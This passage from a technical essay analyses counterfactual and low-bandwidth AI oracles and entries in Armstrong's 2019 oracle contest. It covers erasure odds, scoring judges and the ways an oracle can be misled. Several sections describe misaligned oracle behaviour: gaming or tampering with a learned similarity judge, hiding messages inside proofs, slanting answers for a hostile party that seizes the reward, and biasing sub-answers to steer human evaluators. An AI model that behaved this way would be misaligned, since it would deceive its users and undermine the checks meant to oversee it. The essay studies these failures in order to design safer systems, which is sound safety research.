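A 10% chance of impatience raises the forecast from 6 to about 6.2, and a 50% chance raises it to about 7.3. The oracle bases its forecast on what it expects Alice to do, so a promise she is unlikely to keep helps her little. The error also affects people who have never experienced an erasure, because the answers they read describe a world in which Alice breaks her promise.

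A designer might try to replace the promise by having the oracle assume that every repeat of the question will stay hidden too, but the oracle would then have to forecast a situation that almost never occurs. If answers are erased one time in a hundred, three in a row are erased one time in a million. People who have seen the system fail three times running may behave very oddly, and the oracle would almost never learn whether it had predicted their behavior correctly.

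### The arithmetic of waiting

With an erasure probability of 1%, Alice has a 37% chance of asking a hundred questions without an erasure, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Each erasure blocks that question for the whole of $T$. The wait is a minor nuisance for someone who asks only occasionally, but a serious problem for someone who asks the same question regularly.

Suppose Alice asks a question once a week. On average she reads 99 answers and then has an erasure, after which she waits for $T$ and starts again. The table gives the share of her time that she spends waiting. It also shows how long the judge would need to score 500 hidden answers one after another, with no read episodes in between. (These figures are calculated here from the design and come from no source.)

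| Episode length | Share of time spent waiting | Time to score 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | 9.6 years |
| One month | 4% | 41.7 years |
| One year | 35% | 500 years |
| Eight years | 81% | 4,000 years |

The last column matters because an oracle that learns from its scores learns only from erased episodes. In the toy economy, Armstrong marks his error curves every 500 erased episodes. He doesn't have to wait for them, because a simulated company reports its profit immediately. With real companies and monthly episodes, 500 erased episodes would take 41.7 years, even if nobody read an answer in that time. If Alice asks weekly and reads 99 answers for every one the judge scores, 500 scores would take about 990 years.

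Raising the erasure probability to 10% reduces the 990 years to about 128, but Alice then spends a third of her time waiting instead of 4%. Asking several questions in one run helps more. If every erasure covers all 26 companies, the judge collects more than 500 scores in 20 monthly episodes. The oracle learns less from these scores than it would from 500 separate months, because all the companies experience the same booms and recessions. But 500 months is more than 41 years, which is longer than users can wait.

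### Short and long episodes

Short episodes are easier to run, but they limit what Alice can ask. A month is long enough to check a prediction about a share price but far too short to find out whether a prison reforms its inmates, which was the subject of a low-bandwidth entry in *Contest*. In that entry, a country has privatised its prisons, and the oracle must predict which of several companies will have the lowest reoffending rate over the next four years, with more harmful crimes counting for more. The oracle gets its reward after eight years, based on the prisoners released during the first four.

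The entry doesn't explain the extra four years, but they give people released late enough time to reoffend. If the judge assessed the results after four years, someone released in the last week would have had almost no time to reoffend, and a company that released most of its prisoners late would look excellent. After eight years, everyone has had at least four years to reoffend. The comparison still isn't quite fair, since people released on the first day have had twice as long as those released on the last. Counting only each person's offences in the first four years after release would remove this difference without lengthening the episode.

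The long delay also causes problems. People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer at the start, so its reward depends on eight years of events that the answer can influence, and only the short list of companies limits what it can do. Users also can't ask it another question until the episode ends, so they get only five answers in forty years. A counterfactual version would give most users their answer immediately, but it would need a rule for assigning prisoners when the answer stays hidden. After an erasure, the government would have to wait eight years before asking again.

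A government seems unlikely to keep such a commitment for eight years. Ministers change, and the people who made the commitment may be out of office long before it expires. A trader who has to wait a month for a share price gains at most a few weeks by breaking the rule. Over eight years the temptation is much greater, and by the calculation above, an oracle that predicts users will give in will already have adjusted its answers.

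One participant in *Contest* proposed "erasure insurance", which would compensate users who go without an answer. At an erasure probability of 1%, a user who would lose £1 million by waiting could insure against it for roughly £10,000 a question, plus the insurer's costs. That makes the rule easier to keep, at least where money is an adequate substitute for an answer. But the payout comes only after an erasure, so it is part of the world the oracle describes. If Alice asks about her company's profits, the forecast is for a year in which the company has just received £1 million from its insurer.

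Long episodes are also more likely to overlap with other oracles' episodes. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the entrant who found a flaw in overlapping oracles received $150.

The period named in an entry's question can differ from the episode length, even when both are short. Another of Armstrong's sample entries in *Contest* asks a low-bandwidth oracle which company's value will rise most "over the week", then ranks the companies at the end of the month. If the ranking covers the whole month, the oracle will pick the best company for the month rather than the week, because its reward depends on the ranking.

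### An oracle that chooses when to speak

A more elaborate entry in *Contest* fixes the episode length but lets the oracle decide when its answer arrives. Users choose the length $T$ and a set of possible messages. The oracle picks a message $m_o$ and a time $t_o$ before $T$, and an automatic system delivers the message at that time. If there is an erasure, nothing arrives, and at the end of the episode the users enter the message $m^*$ they wish they had received and the time $t^*$ at which they would have wanted it. The oracle's reward is $-(t^*-t_o)^2$ if it picked the right message and minus infinity if it didn't.

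The entry suggests using this as an alarm for a research programme. If the oracle warned at the start that the programme would become dangerous in its third year, the users might cancel it and lose two years of useful results. A delayed warning lets them keep those results. The users don't find out about an erasure until the end, so until $t_o$ they behave as they would if a message were coming. In Armstrong's own design, Alice knows about the erasure as soon as no answer appears.

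The infinite penalty makes the scheme unworkable with several messages. If the oracle has any doubt about which one the users will choose, every answer has an expected reward of minus infinity, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. The entry's examples can avoid this problem by using a single possible message. Timing is still a problem, because the squared penalty makes the oracle aim for the average time. If the users are equally likely to wish for a warning in month 2 or month 20, the alarm goes off in month 11, nine months too late or too early. The same averaging produced the share price of 130.

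The alarm's silence is also a risk, because users who trust the alarm will take silence to mean that all is well, and after an erasure it stays silent whatever happens. One time in a hundred, the programme would run to the end with users falsely assured that it was safe.

The entrant also proposed letting users end the episode early, for instance when an event they were waiting for has happened, or when they think they are about to lose access to the oracle. If there had been an erasure, they would then enter their preferred message and time, and the oracle would get its reward immediately. If there had been no erasure, ending early would have no effect, but the users would know the oracle had predicted badly, since its message should have reached them already.

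Letting users end an episode early changes what the oracle predicts. It doesn't give the oracle control over its own scoring, because nobody in an erased episode knows what time the oracle picked, so the users can only react to events. But suppose a three-year programme produces an alarming result in month 10, and the users end the episode that day and enter month 9 as the time they would have wanted a warning. Had they waited the full three years, they might have discovered that the result was a measurement error and that the real danger began in month 30. A fixed $T$ makes the oracle aim for the warning that users would want in hindsight, rather than the one they would want at the height of their alarm.

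## How the outcome is calculated

Besides fixing the date when the judge will check the outcome, Alice has to decide what data it will use and how it will turn that data into a number. She has to do this before she asks her question, because in an erased episode the judge runs without human help.

Armstrong lets Alice define her goal less precisely with a low-bandwidth oracle. She enters its reward herself, so she can pursue a goal she would recognise only on seeing it, as long as the oracle can predict her reaction. With a counterfactual oracle, he considers letting her supply part of the value after an erasure, but warns that she would need great discipline to enter it dispassionately, without knowing the prediction.

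### Turning a question into a measurement

No judge can look up the answer to "Will this treatment work?" Here is an invented version that it could score:

1. After an erasure, a named hospital enrols the next 400 patients with a given diagnosis and assigns half of them by lot to the new treatment and half to the usual one.
2. On a fixed date six years after the question, the judge looks up all 400 in the national death register.
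3. $F$ is the percentage of the new-treatment group who were alive five years after enrolling, minus the same percentage for the other group.
4. If the trial never took place, the oracle's reward is zero.

Changing any of these lines changes the oracle's answer, because the oracle forecasts whatever the judge measures. The calculation therefore defines the question the oracle answers, and Alice's English sentence is a label for that calculation.

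The hospital has to run the trial only after an erasure. If a trial costs £5 million and erasures happen one time in a hundred, the average cost per question is £50,000. But the hospital's commitment to run the trial must be genuine, like Alice's promise not to ask again too soon.

The last line of the specification deals with a broken promise. Suppose the treatment would raise survival by 10 percentage points, and there is a 30% chance that the hospital cancels the trial. A judge that recorded a cancelled trial as "no difference" would lead the oracle to report 7. With a fixed reward of zero for cancelled trials, the reward becomes

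$$R = I_E\,I_C\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_C$ is 1 if the trial takes place. The best answer is then $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, C)$, which is 10. This is a simple way to get the conditional expectations that Armstrong says his design can compute. It has a catch: if the hospital tends to cancel trials in which the first patients do badly, the forecast covers only the trials that start well.

An entrant in *Contest* who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, gave a real example of a badly specified question. Forecasters had to predict whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most assumed that this meant a lasting peace and gave it a low probability. The countries signed a treaty that broke down two days later, so these forecasters scored badly. An oracle would have avoided this mistake and given a high probability, which would have misled anyone who cared about lasting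 peace. The entrant added that making a question vaguer doesn't solve the problem, because an oracle asked whether a country will be "safe" has to predict how the people who settle the question will interpret the word.

### When the true outcome comes too late

Because the reward is due by the end of the episode, the judge may have to score the answer against an estimate $f$ instead of the true outcome $F$. The effect follows directly from the scoring formula (the derivation and the figures in this part are the report's own reasoning). The expected reward is now

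$$\mathbb{E}(R \mid o) = \varepsilon\,\big[\,g(o) + \big(\mathbb{E}(f \mid E) - o\big)\,g'(o)\,\big],$$

so the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(f \mid E)$. Compared with the answer that Alice wanted, it is wrong by

$$\mathbb{E}(f \mid E) - \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) = \mathbb{E}(f - F \mid E),$$

which is the expected error of the estimate.

Suppose Alice wants to know how many patients will survive for five years but can wait only one. After a year, 70% of patients will have a healthy level of some marker in their blood, and after five years 40% will be alive. If the judge scores the answer against the marker, the oracle reports 70%, even if it can predict the 40% survival rate. Making the oracle more capable or training it longer would not correct this answer.

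Random errors do much less harm. If the laboratory misreads some markers but errs equally in both directions, the expected value is still 70%, and so the oracle still answers 70%. An oracle that learns from its scores will learn more slowly.

Alice can reduce the systematic error by converting the marker into an estimate of survival. Suppose past records show that half the patients with a healthy marker survive for five years, and a sixth of the others. The judge then computes

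$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.3) = 0.40,$$

and the oracle reports the right figure. The conversion relies on the new treatment leaving the link between marker and survival unchanged. A drug that gave 90% of patients a healthy marker without saving anybody would get an estimate of about 47%.

In general the error vanishes if $f$ is the best possible forecast of $F$ at the scoring date, because the average of good later forecasts equals a good forecast today. One entrant in *Contest* wanted to score treaties on how much they reduce the risk of nuclear war. Nobody can observe that risk directly, so the entrant suggested using the change in the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. That seems a sensible estimate, at least where the site's forecasters have no consistent bias. But the entry fails because the oracle was supposed to draft the treaty, and after an erasure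 no country sees the draft, so the risk of war is the same whatever the oracle wrote. A judge can only reward an answer by comparing it with something, and this score would not depend on the answer.

### Picking the best of many

The bias gets worse when Alice asks about many options and takes the one with the highest forecast. In a simple example, the true values of the treatments average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The judge overestimates some treatments and underestimates others, and these errors also average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The oracle can foresee both the values and the errors. On average, Alice's choice gives her the following results.

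| Treatments on the list | True value of the best one | Forecast for the one she picks | True value of the one she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

In every row, half of the winning forecast is error, although the estimates are right on average across the whole list. A treatment comes out on top partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high, and both effects tend to grow as the list gets longer.

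Alice would do better with an oracle that understood the treatments but couldn't foresee the judge's errors. Its forecasts would be the true values, so she would get 3.24 instead of 2.29 when choosing from a list of a thousand treatments. In this case, a more capable oracle gives worse advice. I expect this to matter in practice, because an oracle that can forecast a treatment's effect on patients can probably also forecast its effect on a blood test.

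### Proofs, programs and public figures

Estimating the reward is not a problem when a computer can check the answer directly. Several entrants in *Contest* proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to prove an important theorem in a formal language. After an erasure, a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects the proof, and the episode can end within minutes.

One version gave a reward of 1 for a correct proof, minus infinity for a false one and zero for running out of time. The infinite penalty is too strict because no computer is perfectly reliable. Every proof has a tiny chance of being wrong, so the oracle would always let the time run out. With a penalty of 99, it would submit a proof only when it was more than 99% sure the proof was correct.

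The proposer of a similar entry worried that an oracle might exploit a bug in the checker, and suggested using several checkers. Another participant noted that a correct proof can contain a hidden message, for instance in the choice of unnecessary steps. Adding a message would not increase a counterfactual oracle's reward, but it would not reduce it either if every valid proof earns the same reward. Rewarding shorter proofs would at least give the oracle a reason to leave out unnecessary steps.

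The same approach works for any problem whose solutions a program can test, and entrants suggested compressing data, folding proteins and writing software that beats a given opponent at a game. An entry by James Miller shows how such a test can go wrong. Researchers had treated 100 mice for cancer five years earlier and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle had to write a program that predicts a mouse's lifespan from a description of the mouse, its cancer and its treatment. The judge would reward the program for being accurate on those 100 mice and for being short. Miller included the reward for brevity to stop the oracle from submitting a copy of itself. But if the oracle has seen the records, the easiest program is one that stores them. A lifespan in days takes about ten bits, so all 100 fit into 125 bytes, plus a little code to tell the mice apart. A program containing real knowledge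 of cancer would surely be longer. To prevent this, the judge should test the program on mice whose records the oracle has never seen.

Published figures are the next easiest outcome. One of the Good Judgment entrant's sample questions was whether the IMF would *report* a country's growth as 6% or higher. The word "report" is a careful choice because the judge can look up the report but not the growth itself. The oracle then has to predict what the publisher will report. If Alice asks about a company's profit and the judge takes it from the published accounts, the oracle's answer includes any exaggeration it expects from the accountants.

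Another entrant would give the oracle every Metaculus question due to resolve before some date, and reward it with the points it would have earned on the site. Alice wouldn't have to write her own definitions, since the site's staff have already written them. But she would have to check that the points work as a proper scoring rule, or the oracle will distort its forecasts to earn more points.

A judge can even use a published number to measure opinion. In one entry, the oracle predicts how the members of a citizens' assembly will vote. The model is Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens, which considered the abortion law. The votes are easy to count, and they reflect what ordinary people conclude after months of hearing evidence. The oracle would therefore predict the public's considered view without anybody having to define it.

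The scoring procedure in the Good Judgment entry lets people read the oracle's hidden answer before its reward is final, a problem nobody raised in the discussion. After an erasure, people wait for the events, write down what happened, then uncover the oracle's probabilities and calculate its score. A hundred probabilities given to four decimal places carry about 1,300 bits, far more than the five that Alice allows her low-bandwidth oracle. An automatic judge should calculate the score, and nobody should see the probabilities afterwards.

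### Questions that need an experiment

Alice often wants to know what would happen if she did something she wouldn't otherwise do. She can get a scored answer only by sometimes doing it. In Armstrong's example of choosing among a million teams, the funder does this by backing two at random after an erasure.

A simple scoring rule rewards the oracle when the team it named happens to be drawn first and then wins. With a million teams and an erasure probability of 1%, a particular team is tested this way once in 100 million questions on average. A funder who asked one question a day would wait about 270,000 years for that test.

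Like rare erasures, these long odds don't change a perfect maximiser's answer, provided that every team is equally likely to be drawn. The oracle will prefer a team with a 40% chance of winning to one with a 70% chance if the first is twice as likely to be drawn, since twice 40 is more than 70. The long odds do matter for a system that has to learn from its scores, because it would hardly ever receive one.

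The funder can fix this by having the oracle give each of the million teams a probability of beating a random rival, and having the judge score only the number for the team drawn first. Every erasure then produces a usable score, so one question in a hundred yields one, instead of one in 100 million. When there is no erasure, a simple program can find the highest number and show the funder only that team's name, so the funder never has to read a million numbers that a superintelligence wrote.

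A low-bandwidth entry in *Contest* used a similar idea. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge each would bring. A program keeps the ranking secret and picks three of the experiments at random. People carry these out, and independent experts rank the results. The oracle gets a positive score only if its order for those three agrees with the experts'. Because nobody knows how the oracle ranked the experiments, its ranking can't affect how hard people work on them or how kindly the experts judge them.

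Another entrant generalised the method to turn any low-bandwidth question into a counterfactual one. After an erasure, users pick an option from the list at random and carry it out, and the oracle gets the usual reward if its hidden choice was the same. The entrant set the reward for a mismatch at minus infinity, but then every choice would have an expected reward of minus infinity and the oracle would have no reason to prefer one over another. Setting the mismatch reward to zero avoids this, provided the real rewards are positive.

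Users of this method must sometimes carry out the action they ask about, and better scoring can't remove that requirement. *Contest* proposes a hacking assistant in which the oracle predicts how a target would respond to a message, and the users actually send the message after an erasure. Anyone who asks what would happen if they did something dangerous must likewise be ready to do it about one time in a hundred. If they would back out, the oracle will predict that, and the experiment it is supposed to forecast will never take place. The method therefore can't answer questions about releasing an untested AI or starting a war.

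### Predicting work that people would have done

The hacking assistant was one of eleven entries from Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Others in the series won the prize for the best counterfactual question. In one of them, users ask the oracle to predict the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, during some future period. If the answer stays hidden, the judge waits until the period is over and measures how similar the oracle's posts are to the ones readers rated highest. Another entry, "Plagiarize the future", extends this to newspapers, journals and any other publication.

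In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, Armstrong explained that the best suggestions used the oracle to speed up difficult human work by finding out what people would have achieved if they had done it. Wei Dai received $350 for one of these entries. The safety argument is attractive because the oracle has a reason to write only what people would have written anyway. Users get that work a year early, but it is only as good as what humans can produce, as a commenter pointed out about a similar scheme for essays.

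The calculation then depends on the similarity measure. Requiring an exact match wouldn't work for long texts, because even an oracle with a 99% chance of getting each word right would reproduce a 1,000-word post only about once in 23,000 attempts. Evan Hubinger, who entered the contest as evhub, thought a workable measure of distance between answers in ordinary language was not hard to build, even with the tools of 2019.

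Such measures commonly turn each text into a list of numbers, $v$, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If the penalty is the squared distance between the two lists, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(o) - v(F)\rVert^2 = \lVert v(o) - m\rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $m$ is the average list over all the texts that people might write. (This calculation and the next are not from the contest.) The oracle does best with a text as close as possible to the average. Suppose researchers are equally likely to publish either of two very different posts, whose lists are 10 apart. Predicting one of them has an expected penalty of 50, because it is either exactly right or wrong by 100. A text halfway between them always costs 25. So the oracle would blend two arguments that nobody would ever have combined, and the result may make no sense.

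The measure also gives little weight to small differences that matter. A proof with one wrong sign could be worthless for research, but it has nearly the same vocabulary and structure as the correct proof, so the oracle would lose almost no reward for the error.

The oracle could avoid both the blending and the similarity measure by giving a probability distribution over all the messages people might write, as one entrant suggested. The judge could then score the oracle by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual message. This is a proper scoring rule, and language models learn to predict text in much the same way. A program would draw one message from the distribution for Alice to read, so she would get something a person might plausibly have written.

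An oracle can also attack the similarity measure. Wei Dai warned that if the measure is itself a machine-learning model, the oracle might produce text designed to fool it, and that users might then have to fall back on something simpler. Counting shared words, for example, leaves little to exploit, but it measures much less of what makes a post good. An attack would also affect what people read, because the oracle writes before the random draw. Alice would be reading a message written to fool the measure, which would most likely be gibberish.

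*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) offers a useful way to sort these attacks. It separates the reward designers intend from the reward a system observes, and describes two forms of tampering. A system can change the program that computes the reward or interfere with the information that reaches the program. The paper distinguishes both from gaming, in which the system leaves the program alone and finds behaviour that the program overrates.

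Erasure protects against only one of these, altering the judge's information, because a hidden answer can't reach the share prices or journals that the judge will consult. The comparison program still processes the answer, so the answer could game the program or change it. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A long text fed into a complicated judge might do something similar.

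In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that making the grading system hard to hack has the same weakness as boxing, because the designers are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them. This objection is much stronger against a learned similarity model than against a judge that only compares two numbers.

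### Panels of judges

Some outcomes are matters of opinion. In William_S's entry, the best-known example from the contest, researchers list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building safe AI. A low-bandwidth oracle picks one, the researchers pick another at random, and they spend a set period thinking about both. The oracle gets its reward if they find its suggestion more useful. Armstrong split the $350 for the best low-bandwidth question between this entry and one by Wei Dai, in which the oracle names a place to look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress. Investigators search there, and the reward depends on how serious a crime they find.

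In a similar entry, the oracle picks the paragraph of a research proposal that most deserves further thought. A team studies it for perhaps three months and then rates its own progress. The entrant admitted that this rewards apparent rather than actual insight, and a reply agreed that the problem would remain until somebody could measure actual insight.

This has the same problem as the one-year marker, because the score measures the panel's opinion rather than the truth. A paragraph that sends the team down a fascinating wrong path might score better than one with a dull but fatal mistake. The selection effect also applies. If the panel's errors vary as much between paragraphs as the paragraphs' real worth does, and the oracle can foresee those errors, half of the apparent insight in the paragraph it chooses will be error.

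Blind judging removes part of the bias. In another of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle looks for the most underrated comment on a forum. Judges rate its choice alongside a few random comments without knowing which is which, so they can't favour a comment because a superintelligence recommended it, but they can still all make the same mistake. Under a counterfactual design, the judges would rate randomly drawn options after an erasure and never see the oracle's answer, but the oracle would still predict their shared mistakes.

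Basing the reward on a price instead of people's opinions doesn't necessarily help. Miller proposed that an oracle choose up to seven ingredients for a new material, with a percentage for each, and get a reward based on the patent's price at auction. Donald Hobson, another participant, pointed out that the oracle could get a high reward by inventing something obviously very dangerous, because several governments would bid to keep it away from one another.

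A participant called cousin_it won the $150 award for identifying the flaw in overlapping oracles. Hubinger received $50 for a scheme in which people answer hard questions with the oracle's help on easier ones, and Christiano received $50 for criticising it. A participant called Gurkenglas won $25 for proposing to use an oracle to see how predictable history was. Armstrong liked the proposal but had no idea how to make it work precisely. The last $25 went to romeostevensit for a list of issues that anyone questioning an oracle should consider.

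### Disasters that destroy the judge

All of this assumes the judge is still working at the scoring date. Wei Dai noted in *Contest* that an oracle asked for future news won't predict a disaster severe enough to disable it or its feedback system, so its answers might give a false sense of security. He said the same about crimes, including those people would most want to prevent, such as releasing a dangerous AI.

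The oracle gets no reward if the judge does not survive, whatever it predicted, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, \text{judge survives})$. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will attack the data centre, and 90% of attacks would destroy the judge. Out of 100 possible futures, the judge survives in 73, and only 3 of those include an attack, so the oracle reports about a 4% chance of an attack. If every attack would destroy the judge, it reports zero.

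The 4% is still a useful warning. In the discussion, Wei Dai realised that if an attack has any chance of failing, the oracle will predict a failed attack, which users can treat as a sign that a successful one may be likely. Someone who knows that the judge survives one attack in ten can multiply the reported odds of 3 to 70 by ten to get the true odds of 30 to 70.

Another participant proposed a repair. The judge pays the oracle immediately, as if the attack had already happened, and corrects the payment later if it is still able to. With Armstrong's rule for $g(o) = o^2$, the advance reward for a predicted probability $o$ is $2o - o^2$. If the scoring date arrives without an attack, the judge takes back $2o$. When the true probability is $p$, the expected reward is

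$$2o - o^2 - (1-p)\,2o = 2po - o^2,$$

which is highest at $o = p$. The oracle now reports 30%, because a world without a judge leaves it with the right reward for a world with an attack.

However, the repair counts every failure of the judge as an attack. If the real danger is 0.1% and the judge has a 2% chance of breaking down for some ordinary reason, the oracle reports a danger of 2.1%, nearly all of which comes from ordinary breakdowns.

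Wei Dai replied that the idea could perhaps work if designers could program the oracle directly to care about its reward, but he saw a deeper problem for an oracle produced by machine learning, which continues learning only in worlds where it survived. In those worlds, every prediction of a successful attack turned out wrong, and the judge took back the advance reward. Training would therefore teach the oracle never to predict a successful attack, even though the formula above is correct.

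### When someone else controls the record

Even if the judge survives, a hostile government or AI may control it, and therefore the oracle's reward, by the scoring date. In *Counterfactual Oracles*, Wei Dai calls this "Reward Takeover on Real Earth". If the oracle foresees this, it may write something that benefits the future controller at the expense of the oracle's present users.

The damage this does depends on what the hostile party controls. Suppose it can only falsify the recorded outcome. The honest forecast of a company's profit is 6, and there is a 1% chance that someone will record 20 instead (these figures are again invented for illustration). Under squared error the best answer is 6.14, which is a minor error. If the false record is a million, however, the best answer is about 10,006, so Alice should limit the values the judge will accept.

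Control of the judge itself is worse, because the hostile party can then reward any answer it likes. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and with probability $h$ the hostile party will take over the judge and give 1 for a slanted answer and 0 for an honest one. If slanting the answer lowers its ordinary score by $\delta$, the oracle gains by doing so when $h > (1-h)\,\delta$. At $h$ = 1%, it would accept any slant that lowers the ordinary score by up to about 1% of the maximum. An answer that is a single number can't be slanted much within that limit, but a long report can omit a warning or recommend the wrong supplier and still score almost as well.

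Longer episodes give a hostile party more time to take over. If the chance of a takeover is 0.5% a year, it is about 0.04% over a month and 4% over eight years. Alice could also have the judge take the median of three independent records, so that falsifying one would not be enough to control the result.

Neither precaution helps if a hostile party writes the text that the oracle is supposed to predict. Chris Leong, another participant in *Contest*, asked what would happen if an AI had written some of the forum posts to manipulate people. An accurate oracle would then reproduce the manipulation, even if nobody tampered with the judge. Wei Dai suggested predicting a more secure forum instead, such as a research team's internal one. He also observed that an AI in the erased world would have to give something up there to gain influence over a world in which the erasure never happened, and it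 might not be the kind of agent that makes such a trade.

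## Using several oracles on one problem

Armstrong's last condition barred entrants from using other oracles on the same problem unless they could justify it. Alice will be most tempted to break this condition just after an erasure. She has asked about a company's profit, the draw has hidden the answer, and another oracle could give her one within seconds. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains why she mustn't ask it.

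Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the two oracles' answers, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the events that those answers are erased. Alice wants $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the expected profit if neither forecast influences anyone. But the first oracle is rewarded whenever $E_1$ happens, so it reports $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1)$. If it foresees that Alice will turn to the other oracle, it forecasts the profit for a year in which people have read that oracle's forecast.

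The error can be large in the toy economy, where publishing a forecast $o$ turns a profit of $p$ into $0.7p + 0.6o$. The paper doesn't make the calculations that follow. Suppose Alice has one backup oracle and gives up if the draw hides its answer too. The backup earns a reward only when nobody has read a forecast, so it reports 6 for the company that would make 6. The first oracle expects Alice to read that 6, and reports the profit that would follow, 7.8. With two backups, the first oracle would report 8.9, and with three, 9.5. Each extra backup closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was supposed to avoid.

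Two oracles running side by side get there at once. Suppose that whenever the draw hides one oracle's answer, Alice reads the other's with probability $q$. Both oracles face the same problem, so both settle on an answer $x$ with

$$x = (1-q)\,p + q\,(0.7p + 0.6x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{p\,(1-0.3q)}{1-0.6q}.$$

This is the formula for an impatient Alice who keeps asking the same oracle. The answer is $1.03p$ at $q = 0.1$ and $1.75p$ at $q = 1$. If each oracle has its own 1% draw, $q$ is 0.99. Both oracles then announce about 10.4 for the company that would have made 6.

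Neither oracle has manipulated anyone. Each honestly predicts what will happen if its own answer stays hidden, and neither can change its reward by changing what people do. The incentive argument therefore still holds for each oracle alone, but the prediction no longer describes a world without forecasts.

### Owners who don't coordinate

Even if Alice is disciplined about her own oracles, she can't stop a rival firm from running one. One participant in an online discussion of the design imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market, each with its own random draw. In the episodes that an oracle learns from, its own forecast is hidden but its rivals' forecasts are public. The oracles therefore learn from the effects of one another's forecasts, and all of them may drift towards the predictions their owners were trying to avoid.

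The problem remains even if each owner has only a small share of the market. Suppose ten owners each have a tenth of the public's attention, and each forecast has a tenth of the full effect on profit. When one owner's forecast is hidden, the other nine still have nine tenths of the full effect, so $q$ is about 0.9 and every oracle announces about 9.5 instead of 6. The owners wouldn't notice, because each would compare its hidden forecasts with the profits that followed and find them accurate.

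The participant suggested that the owners all use the same random number generator, so that every forecast is hidden at once. That would fix the problem with the forecasts, but competitors would have to go without an answer on the same day and trust one another not to look at the hidden forecasts.

### One draw for several answers

Within one organisation a shared draw is easy. Armstrong and O'Rourke already add up the scores when one oracle answers $m$ questions under a single erasure:

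$$R = I_E \sum_{i=1}^{m} S(F_i, o_i).$$

The same arrangement works if each answer comes from a different oracle. All the answers are hidden whenever any oracle can earn a reward, so each oracle forecasts the world Alice asked about.

Independent draws could in principle achieve the same thing if the judge gave rewards only when every draw was an erasure. But $n$ draws, each with erasure probability $\varepsilon$, are all erasures with probability $\varepsilon^n$, so rewards quickly become rare as the number of oracles grows. Alice can raise $\varepsilon$ to compensate, but then she loses many more answers.

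| Oracles | Chance that separate 1% draws hide every answer | Erasure probability per oracle that makes this chance 1% | Chance that at least one answer is then hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 22% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 40% | 92% |

With a shared draw, the chance of losing an answer stays at 1% in every row.

Alice may also start a new oracle as soon as the previous one has shut down with its zero reward. One entrant in *Contest* used this to assemble a long answer from short ones. The users ask a series of counterfactual oracles, one at a time, for short pieces of advice on building a better processor. At the first erasure they stop, build a processor from the advice they have, and score the hidden piece by how well the processor works. At an erasure probability of 1%, they get twenty pieces in a row about 82% of the time. Stopping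 makes this safe because an oracle earns a reward only if its own answer is hidden, and after that nobody reads an answer from a later oracle.

Oracles should count as working on the same problem if one's answer could change the outcome another is forecasting, even if their questions are worded differently. If the draw hides a forecast of a carmaker's profit, but Alice reads another oracle's forecast for the carmaker's only steel supplier, that will probably affect the carmaker too.

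Another entry in *Contest* gives a good reason to add a second oracle, which shares the first one's erasure and predicts its score. If the predicted score is too far below the maximum, the users discard the first answer unread. Under squared error, the expected penalty of an honest forecast is the variance of the outcome, so the predicted score measures how uncertain the first oracle is. The entrant had argued that a counterfactual oracle's uncertain predictions tend to be the self-confirming ones, then corrected this to say that it holds only in certain cases, but the score is still useful as a measure of reliability.

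### Hubinger's nested proposal

Hubinger's entry in *Contest* has people consult the oracle during the episodes in which its answer is hidden. It adapts Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with an AI's help on easier ones, and the AI learns to predict the person's answers.

Suppose Alice asks whether a town should build a flood barrier. If an erasure hides the oracle's answer, a person works on the question instead. That person may ask the same oracle anything except the original question, such as what the barrier would cost or how often the river floods. Each subquestion has its own draw, and if the draw hides that answer too, a person works on the subquestion in the same way. A program finally compares the person's answer to the main question with the hidden one. Hubinger writes the loss as

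$$L_M = d\big(H(Q \mid M),\, M(Q)\big),$$

where $M(Q)$ is the oracle's answer to question $Q$, $H(Q \mid M)$ is the answer of a person who can consult the oracle, and $d$ is a measure of distance between texts.

The attraction is that the oracle predicts someone who has an oracle's help, and that help consists of predictions of other people who had help. Its answers could reflect far more thinking than anyone actually does. If every question leads to ten subquestions and erasures happen one time in a hundred, people answer only about 1.1 questions per erasure on average, because the oracle answers nearly all the subquestions.

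Wei Dai asked whether it was safe to put subquestions to the oracle at that point. The person reads the oracle's answer about the river before the reward for the main question is set, so the oracle could slant that answer to make the person's verdict on the barrier easier to predict.

Christiano wasn't sure he saw the problem. If the oracle tries only to do well on the current question, other questions asked during the evaluation don't matter, and one can think of them as going to different oracles. If it aims for more than that, users are in trouble anyway, since it could use any answer to get itself an easier question next time.

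Both of them have a point, but the nested case is worse by a wide margin, as a calculation that nobody in the discussion made can show. Take an oracle that does care about both questions, and suppose that a slanted answer to the subquestion, a distance $d$ from the truth, reduces its expected squared error on the main question from 25 to 1. The slant costs $d^2$ if the draw hides the subquestion's answer, and gains 24 if it doesn't. The main question's erasure has already happened, so the slant pays whenever

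$$\varepsilon d^2 < (1-\varepsilon) \times 24.$$

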